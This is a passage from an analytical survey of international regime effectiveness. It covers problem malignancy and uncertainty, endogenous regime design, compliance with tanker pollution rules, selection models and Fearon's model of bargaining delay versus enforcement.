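In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) checked these results against the International Regimes Database, which covers 23 environmental regimes, two of them bilateral. The database's builders divided the regimes into 92 elements by component and period, and outside experts coded these using a questionnaire with more than 200 variables. Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, independently coded each of 80 elements, and one expert coded each of the other 12. Counting each expert's answers separately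 gives 172 observations, but they are not all independent because most elements appear twice.

The two projects also measure success differently. The Oslo-Seattle coders compared each result with what would have happened without the regime and with the collective optimum. The database records how far a problem changed over a period and, separately, how much the regime contributed. Because it has no equivalent of the collective optimum, a regime can score well in the database and less well in the Oslo-Seattle data.

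Breitmeier and colleagues calculated partial correlations for both datasets, which hold another factor constant, such as the voting rule or the distribution of power. They repeated the calculation with each of the other factors in turn and averaged the results. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value here means regimes did worse as the problem became more uncertain or more malign.

| Dataset and measure of success | Uncertainty | Malignancy |
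|---|---|---|
| Oslo-Seattle, change in behaviour | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Oslo-Seattle, problem-solving | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| International Regimes Database, compliance | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| International Regimes Database, change in the problem | −0.20 | −0.31 |

(The published average of −0.11 lies outside its own published range, −0.02 to −0.09, so at least one of those figures must be a misprint. All of them are small.)

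Squaring a partial correlation gives the share of variation associated with a factor, out of what remains after controlling for the other factors. In the Oslo-Seattle data, that share for change in behaviour is about 13 per cent for uncertainty and 1 per cent for malignancy. In the database, the share for malignancy is higher, but still only 7 to 10 per cent.

Differences between the two sets of cases may explain part of the gap. On a common scale from 0 to 1, malignancy averaged 0.72 in the Oslo-Seattle data and 0.55 in the database. Breitmeier and colleagues found no systematic difference in malignancy scores for regimes that different people coded in the two datasets. The database's lower average therefore seems to reflect easier problems, not just more generous coding.

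They then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of success. In the database, malignancy lost nearly all its effect on compliance, while uncertainty remained a large obstacle. For change in the problem, neither was statistically significant on its own, but a score that combined them was. Each step up the combined scale cut the odds of a substantial contribution by the regime by between 58 and 78 per cent, depending on the other factors in the model. The same score had a negative effect in the Oslo-Seattle data but was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with at most 37 cases.

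This is fair evidence that problems that are both malign and poorly understood are the hardest to solve. It is weaker evidence that each condition makes the other more harmful, because a combined score would also predict failure if the two effects were only additive.

Breitmeier and colleagues also used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that were sufficient for success or failure. Good knowledge of the problem was part of every combination that led to success in the database, and all but one in the Oslo-Seattle data. Poor knowledge was less consistently part of the combinations that led to failure, and regimes failed in many ways on problems that states understood well. Good knowledge therefore seems close to necessary for success, but does little to guarantee it.

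A plausible reason is that reluctant states can use uncertainty as an argument against acting. The cost of a filter is certain, but a government that does not want to pay can dispute whether the filter would save any forests. Better evidence removes that argument without changing who pays. But uncertainty may itself be partly a result of malignancy. Mitchell and colleagues point out that scientific uncertainty about the climate depends as much on politics, and on who bears the costs, as on the science. If the governments or industries with the most to lose keep a question open, a statistical analysis may attribute to uncertainty some of the harm that conflicting interests caused.

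### Weaknesses in the evidence

The coders knew how each regime had turned out, so someone who had just written a case study of a failed regime may have remembered the disputes and rated the problem as more malign than it seemed at the time. That would strengthen the correlation between malignancy and failure, yet the Oslo-Seattle correlation is still weak. A coder who thought a problem was very hard may also have rated a modest result too generously, which would weaken the correlation.

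Analysts can easily fall into judging a problem's difficulty by whether states solved it, as the ozone regime shows. Barrett calls protecting the ozone layer and eradicating smallpox "relatively easy" compared with many of the problems that remain. He may be right, but the ozone negotiators lacked some of the facts that make the problem look easy now. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the negotiators succeeded before scientists had fully resolved the uncertainty. If analysts label problems benign or malign according to whether they were solved, no case can contradict the theory that malign problems are harder to solve, and the theory explains nothing.

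Both datasets are also small. The Oslo-Seattle correlations rest on 29 to 35 cases, several of which are phases or parts of the same regime and so share members and history. In the database, the core model correctly sorted 63 per cent of observations by whether the regime contributed much to changing the problem, while tossing a coin would get about half right.

Like the counts of organisations, both datasets leave out negotiations that never produced a regime. If negotiations over the most malign problems usually fail before anything is signed, the regimes that exist will tend to deal with milder problems. The datasets would then make malignancy seem less important than it is, because they would miss much of the harm it does.

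A problem's structure can also change. A new technology may make restraint easier, or a government may discover that its own citizens are at risk. Sometimes the regime itself causes the change. In the Oslo-Seattle data, regimes that improved knowledge of their problem also tended to change behaviour more, with an average partial correlation of 0.59. If a coder rates the problem as well understood after the regime has improved that knowledge, the problem will look easier in the data partly because of the regime's own work.

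For the study of failure, the model's most serious weakness is that it could not predict decline. Breitmeier and colleagues added the most important additional factor in each dataset to the model, then tested whether changes in its score matched changes in a regime's effectiveness from one period to the next. It predicted 72 per cent of the improvements in behaviour in the Oslo-Seattle data and 80 per cent of the improvements in compliance in the database. None of the declines it predicted took place, and it missed all those that did. The test was limited because three of the four measures recorded no declines. Even so, the evidence supports using malignancy and uncertainty to explain why some regimes achieve less than others, but not why a working regime falls apart.

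### Making the label predictive

Calling a problem "malign" would be a prediction if analysts did so before they knew the result. They could do this for current negotiations, or for past ones by giving coders only documents written before the talks. The coders would need indicators that do not depend on how well states cooperated, such as the share of the benefit from acting that a state keeps, the cost of the best available substitute, and whether the states that must act are the ones that suffer from the problem.

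The database scores a problem's malignancy by adding together the incompatibility of states' interests and their incentives to disobey the rules. Breitmeier and colleagues report in a footnote that one of their findings on power reverses when they measure malignancy by the incentive to disobey instead. Analysts would therefore have to choose the measure in advance, rather than pick whichever one fits the cases.

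A useful forecast would also have a date and a probability. An analyst might write that, given present technology and knowledge, a group of states has a 20 per cent chance of halving a pollutant within ten years. If a cheap substitute appeared in the fourth year, the analyst could issue a new forecast but would have to keep the old one. The forecasts would have to cover negotiations that produced no treaty as well as those that did. After enough forecasts, anyone could check whether states failed more often on problems labelled malign than on others, and whether the label predicted failure better than the past success rate of similar negotiations.

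## Does a regime's design matter, or does it only reflect what states wanted?

A malign problem can make a regime fail, and it can also affect how states design the regime. Governments ask for inspections and penalties when they expect cheating, and rarely do otherwise. States therefore choose a design in response to the same incentives that later influence whether they keep to it, a difficulty political scientists call endogeneity. As a result, anyone who compares regimes with penalties to regimes without them is partly comparing hard problems with easy ones.

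Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, illustrates the difficulty with two treaties. Only a limited number of factories made the substances that destroy ozone, whereas millions of people could smuggle protected animals and plants. This difference made the convention on trade in endangered species much harder to enforce than the Montreal Protocol. It also influenced which enforcement provisions states chose and what role they gave companies and campaign groups in monitoring. If one treaty works better than the other, its rules may be the reason, or the number of potential offenders may explain both the rules and the result.

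### How a useful rule can look harmful

Suppose there are 200 regimes, half for easy problems and half for hard ones. Penalties raise the success rate from 80 to 90 per cent on easy problems and from 30 to 40 per cent on hard ones. But states mostly adopt penalties where they expect trouble, so 80 of the regimes for hard problems have them and only 20 of those for easy problems do.

| | Successes with penalties | Successes without penalties |
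|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Hard problems | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All problems | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Penalties raise the success rate in every row except the last, where they seem to lower it by 20 points. An analyst who knows which problems are hard can correct this error by giving hard and easy problems equal weight. Regimes with penalties then succeed 65 per cent of the time and those without 55 per cent, which recovers the true difference of 10 points.

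The correction depends on the 20 hard cases that lack penalties. If every hard case had penalties and no easy case did, the success rates would be 40 and 80 per cent, and no calculation could separate the effect of the penalties from that of the problem's difficulty. In the extreme case, which Mitchell calls "perfect endogeneity", someone who knew everything about a problem could predict the regime's design, and the design would have no influence of its own. Mitchell doubts that this happens in practice, because it would mean that negotiators never make real choices.

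### Rational design and the realist reply

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, assume that states create institutions and choose their rules to further their own goals. They look at five features: who may join, which issues the institution covers, how far it centralises tasks such as collecting information, who controls its decisions, and how easily it can adapt. They explain differences in these features by the problems states face, namely disputes over who gains most, incentives to cheat, the number of states and the inequalities among them, and uncertainty. For example, the countries that produce most patents took the issue of patent rules to the World Trade Organization (WTO) rather than the World Intellectual Property Organization, the seemingly obvious place for it, because the WTO had better enforcement.

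This account explains why designs differ. If states always chose the best design open to them, bad design could never explain a failure, but Koremenos and colleagues concede in a footnote that many attempts at design fail because states misunderstand their circumstances, misjudge how others will react or simply make mistakes.

Realists, who see world politics mainly as a contest for power among states with no authority above them, doubt that design matters much. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, concluded that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior" and basically reflect the distribution of power. On this view, the balance of power between the two superpowers, not NATO, kept the peace in Europe during the Cold War, and NATO was a tool the United States used to manage that balance.

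The only contrary evidence Mearsheimer would accept was cooperation that cheating, or the fear of it, would have prevented without the institution. He found very little of it. Even the political scientist Robert Keohane, who had studied the International Energy Agency, called its response to the 1979 oil crisis a fiasco, though its members were rich Western democracies and so good candidates for cooperation.

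Keohane and Martin (1995) asked in reply why major states would spend resources on expanding institutions that do not matter. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer a more congenial theory. The spending suggests that governments expected results, but they may have been wrong. Koremenos and colleagues offer a better argument against the realists. They point out that Japan and Germany have been unable to reverse the 1944–45 decision that kept them off the UN Security Council. The rule has outlasted the distribution of power that produced it, so it is more than a reflection of present power, though the example doesn't show how much the rule changes what states do.

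### Rules that states would have kept anyway

In the early 1990s several scholars, now known as the managerial school, observed that states mostly comply with treaties even though punishment is rare. They concluded that future treaties would need little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the observation but not the conclusion. They compared this reasoning to that of a school official who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, hears few wrong notes at the next concerts and decides that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestra may have switched to easier music. States can likewise achieve high compliance by choosing treaties that require little of them.

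To allow for this, Downs and colleagues looked at a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They showed why depth matters with a model of two states that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty and agree to lower it. If one state cheats, both return to the high tariff for a set number of periods. Each state values the next period's payoff at 95 per cent of the present one's. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from keeping the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. A cut of 5 per cent needs two periods of punishment. Even the threat of never cooperating again can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

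Downs and colleagues then asked whether states had made deep agreements without strong enforcement, and found few. The second strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 per cent, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Even the Montreal Protocol looks shallow in their account. They cite Barrett's view that it may not have improved much on what states would have done separately, and note that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification.

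Later arms treaties are harder to classify as deep or shallow. One cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent and seems to have needed little enforcement. Downs and colleagues hesitate to call it deep, because the Soviet political system was disappearing and nobody knows what it would otherwise have built. Their doubt about the baseline is fair, but it also shows how easily a defender of the theory can explain away an awkward case, since states might have wanted any deep treaty that worked without penalties for other reasons.

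Trade offers better support for the theory, because enforcement grew as cooperation deepened. Under the old trade agreement, either side in a dispute could block a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When states cut trade barriers further and set up the WTO, they also agreed that rulings would take effect unless every member objected. But this evidence also has an endogeneity problem, because governments that had become keener on open markets may have been more willing to accept both lower barriers and stronger enforcement.

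The selection argument weakens the case for doing without penalties. It provides less support for Mearsheimer's view, because in the tariff model the length of the punishment determines which treaties can last.

### Two rules for the same tankers

Comparing different rules for the same problem is a direct way to limit endogeneity. Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater to stay stable on the return voyage. The water mixed with leftover oil, and crews pumped the mixture into the sea. One international rule limited how much oil they could discharge. Another required owners to install equipment. Separate ballast tanks kept seawater out of the cargo tanks, and a second system washed the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Large tankers built after 1982 had to have both.

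*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) compared compliance with the two rules. Shipping companies had strong economic reasons to break both, and both covered the same countries over the same period. Yet compliance with the equipment rule was much higher. The difficulty of the problem can't explain much of this difference, because it was nearly the same for both rules.

The likely reason is that the equipment rule was easier to check. A crew can discharge oil far out at sea with nobody watching, and can choose to do so on every voyage. An owner who leaves out a ballast tank has to hide its absence during construction and then from inspectors in every port. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) explains that the successful rules worked by preventing most violations, so punishing offenders afterwards mattered less.

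This is much better evidence than a comparison of unrelated treaties, but it shows only what happened after states adopted both rules, not why they adopted the equipment rule when they did. Mitchell (1993) describes how leadership on oil pollution passed from Britain, which was moderately powerful and only mildly committed, to the United States, which was far more powerful and cared far more about the environment. The shipping industry had preferred discharge limits because they cost less than compulsory equipment. American power would explain part of the gap in compliance if the United States pushed harder on the equipment rule, but not if it supported both rules equally.

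### Comparing similar problems

Few regimes contain two rules that are so easy to compare. In 2006 Mitchell proposed a broader method, comparing agreements that deal with nearly the same problem. Comparative projects in the previous decade had often done the reverse. Miles and colleagues, for instance, deliberately picked regimes that faced different kinds of problems, which made their results more representative but made it hard to separate the effects of a regime's design from those of the problem's difficulty.

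Mitchell's example was tuna on the high seas. Since 1950 states had negotiated more than fifty multilateral fisheries agreements, eight of them for high-seas tuna, though two of the eight never entered into force. The fleets and the world market were much the same, and in each case every state gained if the others fished less. Yet some agreements set quotas, while others closed areas or seasons, set a minimum size for fish or limited fishing effort, and only some of these rules were binding. States facing almost the same incentives could evidently choose among several kinds of rule.

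If all agreements of one kind share a feature, that suggests states could not have left it out. For example, if every high-seas fishery agreement has a scientific committee, states probably could not have reached an agreement without one. A researcher should then compare different kinds of committee rather than imagine a regime with none.

Even similar cases, such as tuna fisheries, need checking for differences in the number of states involved, the size of the boats, the price of the fish and what scientists know about the stock. These can also change over time. If catches fall after scientists learn more about a stock and states tighten the quota, the fleets may be responding to the quota or directly to the science. The measure of success must also suit the problem. A treaty to end whaling succeeds if catches stay low, but a fishery treaty should first reduce catches and then, as the stock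 recovers, let them rise above the level that overfishing would have left.

Such a comparison covers only a handful of agreements, so it can't produce precise estimates. It is mainly useful for showing which alternatives states had and whether states that chose differently got different results.

### Modelling the choice to join

Where there are many countries to study, researchers can model how states choose whether to accept a rule. Suppose 90 per cent of the states that accept a rule behave as it requires, and so do 50 per cent of the states that refuse it. If 80 per cent of the states that accepted would have behaved that way anyway, the rule added only 10 points of the 40-point gap. The other 30 reflect which states chose to join.

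A selection model tries to separate a rule's effect from the influence of what states already wanted. It uses one equation to estimate which states accept the rule and another to estimate how states behave. If states that were not expected to accept the rule do so, and also behave better than expected, an unmeasured trait probably explains both, such as having a finance minister determined to reform. The model estimates the influence of such traits and subtracts it.

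A dispute about the International Monetary Fund shows how much the answer can depend on the method. Governments that accept Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had made this promise were less likely to impose restrictions, and concluded that the legal commitment restrained them. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that accepting the article mainly shows which states were already inclined to keep payments free. When she used a selection model that allowed for unmeasured traits, she found that the commitment had little effect of its own.

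Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. They criticised the strong statistical assumptions in von Stein's model and instead used matching, which compares states that accepted with similar states that did not. Their estimate was close to the original one.

Matching can account only for traits that researchers have measured, so it would miss the determined minister. A selection model can allow for him, but its results may depend heavily on its assumptions about what nobody observed. A result that holds under both methods deserves more confidence than a result from either alone, and the Article VIII result did not hold under both. The same methods could in principle test a design feature, by modelling which treaties include penalties, but there are far fewer comparable treaties than countries.

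### Too narrow or too broad

Negotiators may also get the design wrong even when they all want an agreement that works. *Why is it hard to solve environmental problems?* (Young and Stokke 2020) describes two opposite errors. Institutional reductionism means simplifying a problem so much that the regime leaves out something essential. Institutional overload means adding so many issues, goals or participants that states can't agree, or that nobody can run the resulting regime.

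Their example of reductionism comes from the north-east Atlantic, where one international body manages fishing and another protects the marine environment. When the environmental body raised the need to protect rare cold-water corals from trawlers, the fisheries body replied that only it could restrict fishing internationally. The two bodies had largely the same member states, so a conflict between countries does not explain the gap in protection. A conflict between ministries might explain it, because fisheries and environment officials answer to different groups at home. The fisheries body later closed some areas to bottom trawling, following the boundaries that the environmental body was drawing for its protected areas, and neither body had to give up any powers.

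Adding issues to a negotiation can help. Talks on marine life in the high seas covered four topics, and one of them, help with technology and training, was important in winning over developing countries. Young and Stokke doubted in 2020 whether negotiators could turn the whole package into a coherent agreement. States adopted an agreement in 2023, so an agenda this broad doesn't have to end in stalemate, but adoption doesn't show that the agreement will work. The five coastal states of the central Arctic Ocean began talks on fishing there by themselves and found that they were too few. They then brought in China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, and kept everyone else out to make agreement easier.

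A regime can also be too narrow because it ignores politics. Norway and the Soviet Union managed the world's largest cod stock together during the Cold War while disputing part of the sea where it lived. Both countries could inspect boats in an area that included the disputed waters, so that neither weakened its claim by accepting the other's inspectors. Young and Stokke think an agreement about fish alone would have had little chance.

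They offer these ideas as hypotheses, with examples but no statistical test. Almost any failed regime left something out or took on something unnecessary, so the two terms, like the label "malign", are useful for prediction only if an analyst applies them before the outcome is known.

### When is a design a bad one?

Blaming a regime's failure on bad design implies that the same states would have accepted a better design. If they would have accepted nothing better, the failure came from their interests, however poor the rules look.

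The tanker rules show why both conditions matter. The equipment rule clearly produced better compliance than the earlier discharge limits, but relying on those limits was not necessarily a mistake. Britain had led the early efforts with much less power than the United States, and the industry objected to the cost of equipment. Unless documents from the early talks show that enough governments would have accepted an equipment rule, the early regime's weakness may simply reflect what governments wanted. The coral case meets both conditions more easily, because largely the same states later accepted the better arrangement without any change in the powers of either body. An analyst would still have to check that those states' interests had not changed in the meantime.

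Similar agreements can also indicate whether negotiators had an alternative. If a tuna agreement with non-binding limits fails, and comparable states have accepted binding limits elsewhere, its negotiators probably had that option too. Their choice can be called a mistake only if they could have known at the time that binding limits would work better.

It is usually uncertain whether states will accept a treaty. In the example of the 200 regimes, penalties raise the chance of success on a hard problem from 30 to 40 per cent. Suppose states are certain to sign the treaty without penalties, and that the problem goes unsolved if they sign nothing. The version with penalties is then the better choice only if states are more than 75 per cent likely to sign it, because at 75 per cent its overall chance of success is 0.75 × 40 = 30 per cent, the same as without penalties.

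## Why can an enforceable agreement be harder to reach?

The conditions that make a treaty hold may also delay its signing. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states nearly always have to bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt and then enforce the one they choose. Stein and others had treated bargaining and enforcement as separate kinds of problem. Fearon put them into one model and found that when states give more weight to future payoffs (a longer "shadow of the future"), agreements are easier to enforce, but states may also hold out longer over the terms.

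### The model

Two states can choose between two deals, such as a trade agreement with or without a particular concession by state 2. Each deal gives state 1 a share, between 0 and 1, of a yearly benefit and gives state 2 the rest.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | The deal state 1 prefers | 0.7 |
| y | The deal state 2 prefers | 0.3 |
| z | Either deal, when it does not matter which | |
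| c₁, c₂ | What each state loses per year without cooperation | 0.25 each |
| a | What a state gains per year by cheating while the other cooperates | 2 |
| b | What the cheated state loses per year | More than 2 |
| Δ | The detection lag, in years | |
| r | The discount rate; a low r means a long shadow of the future | 0.10 or 0.02 |

(The values are illustrative. At r = 0.10, a payoff next year is worth about 90 per cent of the same payoff now.)

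In the first phase, a war of attrition, each state decides how long to hold out for its preferred deal. Both lose c every year until one gives in and accepts the other's deal. In the second phase, the states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. If one cheats, the other notices and responds after Δ years, and neither ever cooperates again, a punishment known as a grim trigger.

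The second phase has to be solved first, because states bargain with an eye to what will happen afterwards. Keeping deal z for ever is worth z/r to state 1. Cheating brings a for Δ years and then a loss of c₁ in every later year. State 1 therefore keeps the deal if

z ≥ a(1 − e^(−rΔ)) − c₁e^(−rΔ)

State 2 makes the same calculation with 1 − z and c₂. The deal lasts only if neither wants to cheat, so the smaller of two limits applies:

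rΔ ≤ min{ ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)], ln[(a + c₂)/(a − 1 + z)] }

The left side is small when states are patient or catch cheating quickly. The limit on the right is lower when cheating brings a larger gain and higher when non-cooperation does more harm. If non-cooperation harms both states equally, the limit is highest for an even split, because the state with the smaller share is more tempted to cheat. In the example, rΔ can be at most 0.28 for either of the two deals, but an even split could be enforced with rΔ as high as 0.41.

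If both deals pass this test, the states have something to fight over. At r = 0.10, getting x instead of y would bring state 1 an extra 0.4 a year for ever, which is worth 0.4/0.10 = 4 today. Each year of waiting costs it 0.55, since it misses the 0.3 it could have had under y and also loses 0.25. Waiting is just worth the cost if state 2 gives in at a rate of 0.55/4, or about 14 per cent a year. If state 2 were more likely to give in than that, state 1 would never concede, and if it were less likely, state 1 would concede at once. State 2 is in the same position. A standoff can therefore last only if each gives in at exactly the rate that keeps the other undecided, and the expected time to agreement is then

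t = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In the example this is 0.4/(0.10 × 1.1), or 3.6 years. If r falls to 0.02, it is 18 years.

| Discount rate r | Longest detection lag either deal can survive | Expected delay before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.05 | 5.6 years | 7.3 years |
| 0.02 | 14 years | 18 years |

Both columns grow because a patient state puts more weight on the years of cooperation it would lose by cheating and on the years in which it would enjoy the better deal. When r falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the prize for holding out rises from 4 to 20, while the loss from a year of waiting stays at 0.55.

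The formula assumes that neither state gives in on the first day, but the model also has equilibria in which one does. Delay can also be short if both sides lose a lot without a deal. Fearon gives a case where each side loses 5 a year without a deal and the better deal is worth only 1 a year more than the worse one. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the two sides have at least a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within a year.

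Patient states wait longer but mind waiting less, so by their own valuation they don't lose a larger share of the possible gains. In the example, at every discount rate, each state can expect no more than if it had immediately accepted the worse deal, which is worth 0.3 a year. The extra years matter more to anyone who suffers from the problem in the meantime and has no part in the talks.

### Which negotiations take place

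If neither deal could be enforced, the states would have no reason to bargain seriously. They might discuss how to improve monitoring, sign something vague for political reasons, or not talk at all. So serious talks will mostly be about problems where states already think they can enforce a deal.

Suppose states face 100 problems. On 60 of them, cheating would ruin any agreement, so the states never open serious talks. They negotiate on the other 40, agree on 30 and fail on 10 because neither side will accept the other's terms. A researcher who studied only the 40 negotiations would find that bargaining caused every failure, although the expectation of cheating had prevented six times as many agreements. Downs and colleagues made a similar point earlier about signed treaties, but Fearon's version applies before anyone signs.

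The model may explain why so many case studies find little fear of cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little sign of it at the 1978 Bonn summit on economic policy. In trade talks, governments mostly argued about who would make the last concession. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round of the 1960s made the key concessions only when the US president's authority to negotiate was about to expire. Governments later learned that such deadlines could move, and during the Uruguay Round the United States and the European Community let several pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon thinks they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them. This fits the model, but he acknowledges that trade talks are also slow because the subject is complicated and governments need time to build support at home.

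### The early Cold War

To avoid the selection problem, Fearon proposed studying an issue over time, including the years without serious talks. His main case is the arms competition between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s.

Part of the history supports the usual emphasis on enforcement. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and American governments said they could not rely on any disarmament agreement without them. Soviet leaders refused because they did not believe inspectors would refrain from spying, and nobody could enforce a promise that they would. Nikita Khrushchev told an American envoy that a mouse in a room with cheese will go for the cheese. The two sides spent six years negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. In 1963 they settled for a ban that excluded underground tests, and each side could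 check compliance from outside the other's territory. Satellites later allowed them to count missiles from space, and serious talks on limiting missiles followed. The hard questions in those talks were which weapons to count and how many each side could keep.

But Fearon argues that poor monitoring was not the main obstacle in the 1950s. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had found that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching, and concluded that there was no shared interest in a deal. Fearon instead sees a war of attrition. In a memo of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. On this reading, Dulles accepted the cost of the arms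 race because he expected the Soviets to give in first.

The memo is good evidence that one leading official thought this way. It is weaker evidence for the model's most surprising prediction, that states hold out longer when they are more patient. According to Fearon, both governments took a long view throughout the period, so the case can't show what would have happened if they had cared less about the future. Evangelista thought that the US military chiefs, who did not see the arms race as costly, could block concessions. Fearon disputes that they had a formal veto, but accepts that the arms race might have continued without a war of attrition if President Eisenhower could not have overruled them.

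### How much depends on the assumptions

Fearon says his most restrictive assumption is probably that the states can choose between only two deals. Real negotiators can often compromise, and in the example an even split would give each state 0.5 a year, well above the 0.3 it can expect from a standoff. In standard models where states know each other's costs and can propose any division, they agree without delay, however patient they are.

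Delay can return when states do not know each other's costs of non-cooperation. A state that loses little from non-cooperation can show this by waiting, since a state that loses more would have given in sooner. Fearon works through a version in which each state's cost is between 1 and 2, only its own government knows the figure, and the winner takes the whole benefit. At a discount rate of 0.10, a state with a cost of 2 gives in immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 after 4 years, and one with a cost of 1.2 after 11 years. Halving the discount rate doubles these times, because waiting is less painful and so a state has to wait longer to be convincing.

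This version still allows only two deals. When states can make any offer and also have secrets, some models produce long standoffs, while in others the states agree immediately as delay does them less harm. Fearon concedes that the theory gives no clear answer.

He chose the grim trigger for convenience. A milder punishment would make fewer deals enforceable, but a state would gain just as much from getting the better deal among those that remained. He does have to assume that the way states punish cheating does not depend on how the negotiations went.

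The model also leaves out side payments. State 1 could take the 0.7 deal and pay 0.2 a year to state 2, leaving them with equal shares. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, showed why such payments may fail even when they cost nothing to make and the agreement is enforceable. Deep cooperation can leave a state dependent on its partner. For example, if its factories have retooled for one export market, the partner can threaten to close that market and demand new terms. A vulnerable state therefore wants compensation in advance. But a state that is not vulnerable has reason to claim that it is, either to receive compensation or to avoid paying it. Neither side can believe the other, so they may settle for a shallow agreement even though both could have gained from a deep one.

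Canadian opponents of the 1988 free trade agreement with the United States had a similar fear of dependence. Canada signed anyway and made most of the concessions. Urpelainen notes that this fits his model, in which the more vulnerable state sometimes compensates the less vulnerable one. The example shows that the fear was real, but not that it prevented a deeper agreement.

When more than two states are negotiating, a state that holds out also risks the others going ahead without it. During talks on Europe's single market in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of forming their own free trade area when negotiations with Britain stalled. A 10 per cent chance each year of being left out would have much the same effect on Britain's bargaining as adding 0.10 to its discount rate. The threat doesn't work against a state whose participation is essential.

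### Evidence on patience

Nobody can observe a government's discount rate, so Fearon used how long states expect an agreement to last as a rough substitute. Border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement may be permanent, often produce long standoffs, whereas central banks usually agree quickly to intervene jointly in currency markets. The comparison fits the model, but the standoffs may also last longer because land and political power are harder to divide than the cost of buying a currency.

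Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) reports a laboratory experiment that varied how likely a bargaining game was to continue. In each round, one student proposed how to divide a resource, and another accepted or rejected the offer. Rejection cost both students money and led to a lottery for the whole resource, which the proposer had a 30 per cent chance of winning in the first round and a 70 per cent chance in later rounds. After each round, the game had a 30 per cent chance of continuing in one group and a 70 per cent chance in the other. Each group had 36 students.

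Once the students had some experience, they rejected 51 per cent of first-round offers when the game was likely to end soon and 63 per cent when it was likely to continue, a difference that is only marginally significant. The difference was clearer among offers of at least half the resource, at 45 and 61 per cent. A more important future made costly conflict more common, but for a different reason from the one in the war of attrition. These students had cause to fight early because their opponent was about to become stronger. Tingley was testing an earlier model by Fearon about shifts in power, so the result supports the general idea that the future can harm bargaining but is little evidence about the delay formula.

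Studies of real governments have trouble measuring the shadow of the future. Tingley describes a study by Bearce, Floros and McKibben that estimated it from states' shared memberships in international organisations, their economic growth and the time until their next election. He doubts that these measure it cleanly, because growth, for example, could affect negotiations in many other ways.

### Does enforcement put governments off?

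Governments might also avoid an enforceable agreement because they doubt they can keep it themselves. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015), in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, tested this on 95 American policy elites. They had 22 years of relevant experience on average and included former members of Congress, trade negotiators, senior officials and business executives.

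Each participant read about a trade agreement. Half, chosen at random, read that any country that broke the rules would be punished promptly, and the rest read that the treaty had no formal means of punishment. Participants rated how likely they were to support joining, on a five-step scale with each step covering 20 percentage points. They then learned that the United States had a 50 per cent chance of being unable to comply, and rated the agreement again.

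The share who put their chance of joining above 60 per cent fell from 64 to 37 per cent, and the average rating fell by about 15 points. Formal enforcement added only about 3 points to this fall, which is well within the range of chance. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that officials dislike making promises they may break, even if no institution will punish them. In another study they had found that enforcement made people more willing to join.

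The researchers also measured patience by offering participants a series of choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days. The risk of non-compliance reduced support more among more patient participants, with a difference of about 11 points between people two standard deviations apart in patience. This suggests that patient participants worried about lasting harm, such as a loss of reputation or later retaliation. However, the researchers did not assign patience at random and could not distinguish between these worries.

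The finding on enforcement is less certain than the finding on risk. In the main regression, the estimated effect of enforcement was a further fall of 5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 3, so a moderate deterrent effect is still possible. The researchers also reminded all participants that breaking the agreement could damage American credibility, so formal punishment may have added less. Most importantly for Fearon's argument, participants could only accept or reject a fixed agreement. The experiment shows that enforcement need not deter officials who like the terms, but it didn't test whether they would have bargained harder over the terms of an agreement with penalties.

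### Shorter treaties and escape clauses

Negotiators can lower the stakes by making an agreement temporary. At a discount rate of 0.02, getting the better deal in the example is worth 20 if the deal lasts forever but 1.9 if it lasts five years. In Fearon's model, states agree sooner when the gains from cooperation will last for a shorter time. A known end date could tempt them to cheat in the final period, but he considers this a minor problem because small changes to the model, such as uncertainty about the date, remove it.

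Even when a treaty has an expiry date, states have reason to hold out for a better deal if they expect to renew it on similar terms, because the first terms may decide the next. An expiry date works best when a state that does badly under the treaty has a real chance of changing the terms later. Barbara Koremenos, who also helped develop the theory of rational design, has argued that states use expiry dates and planned renegotiation when they cannot foresee how an agreement will distribute the gains.

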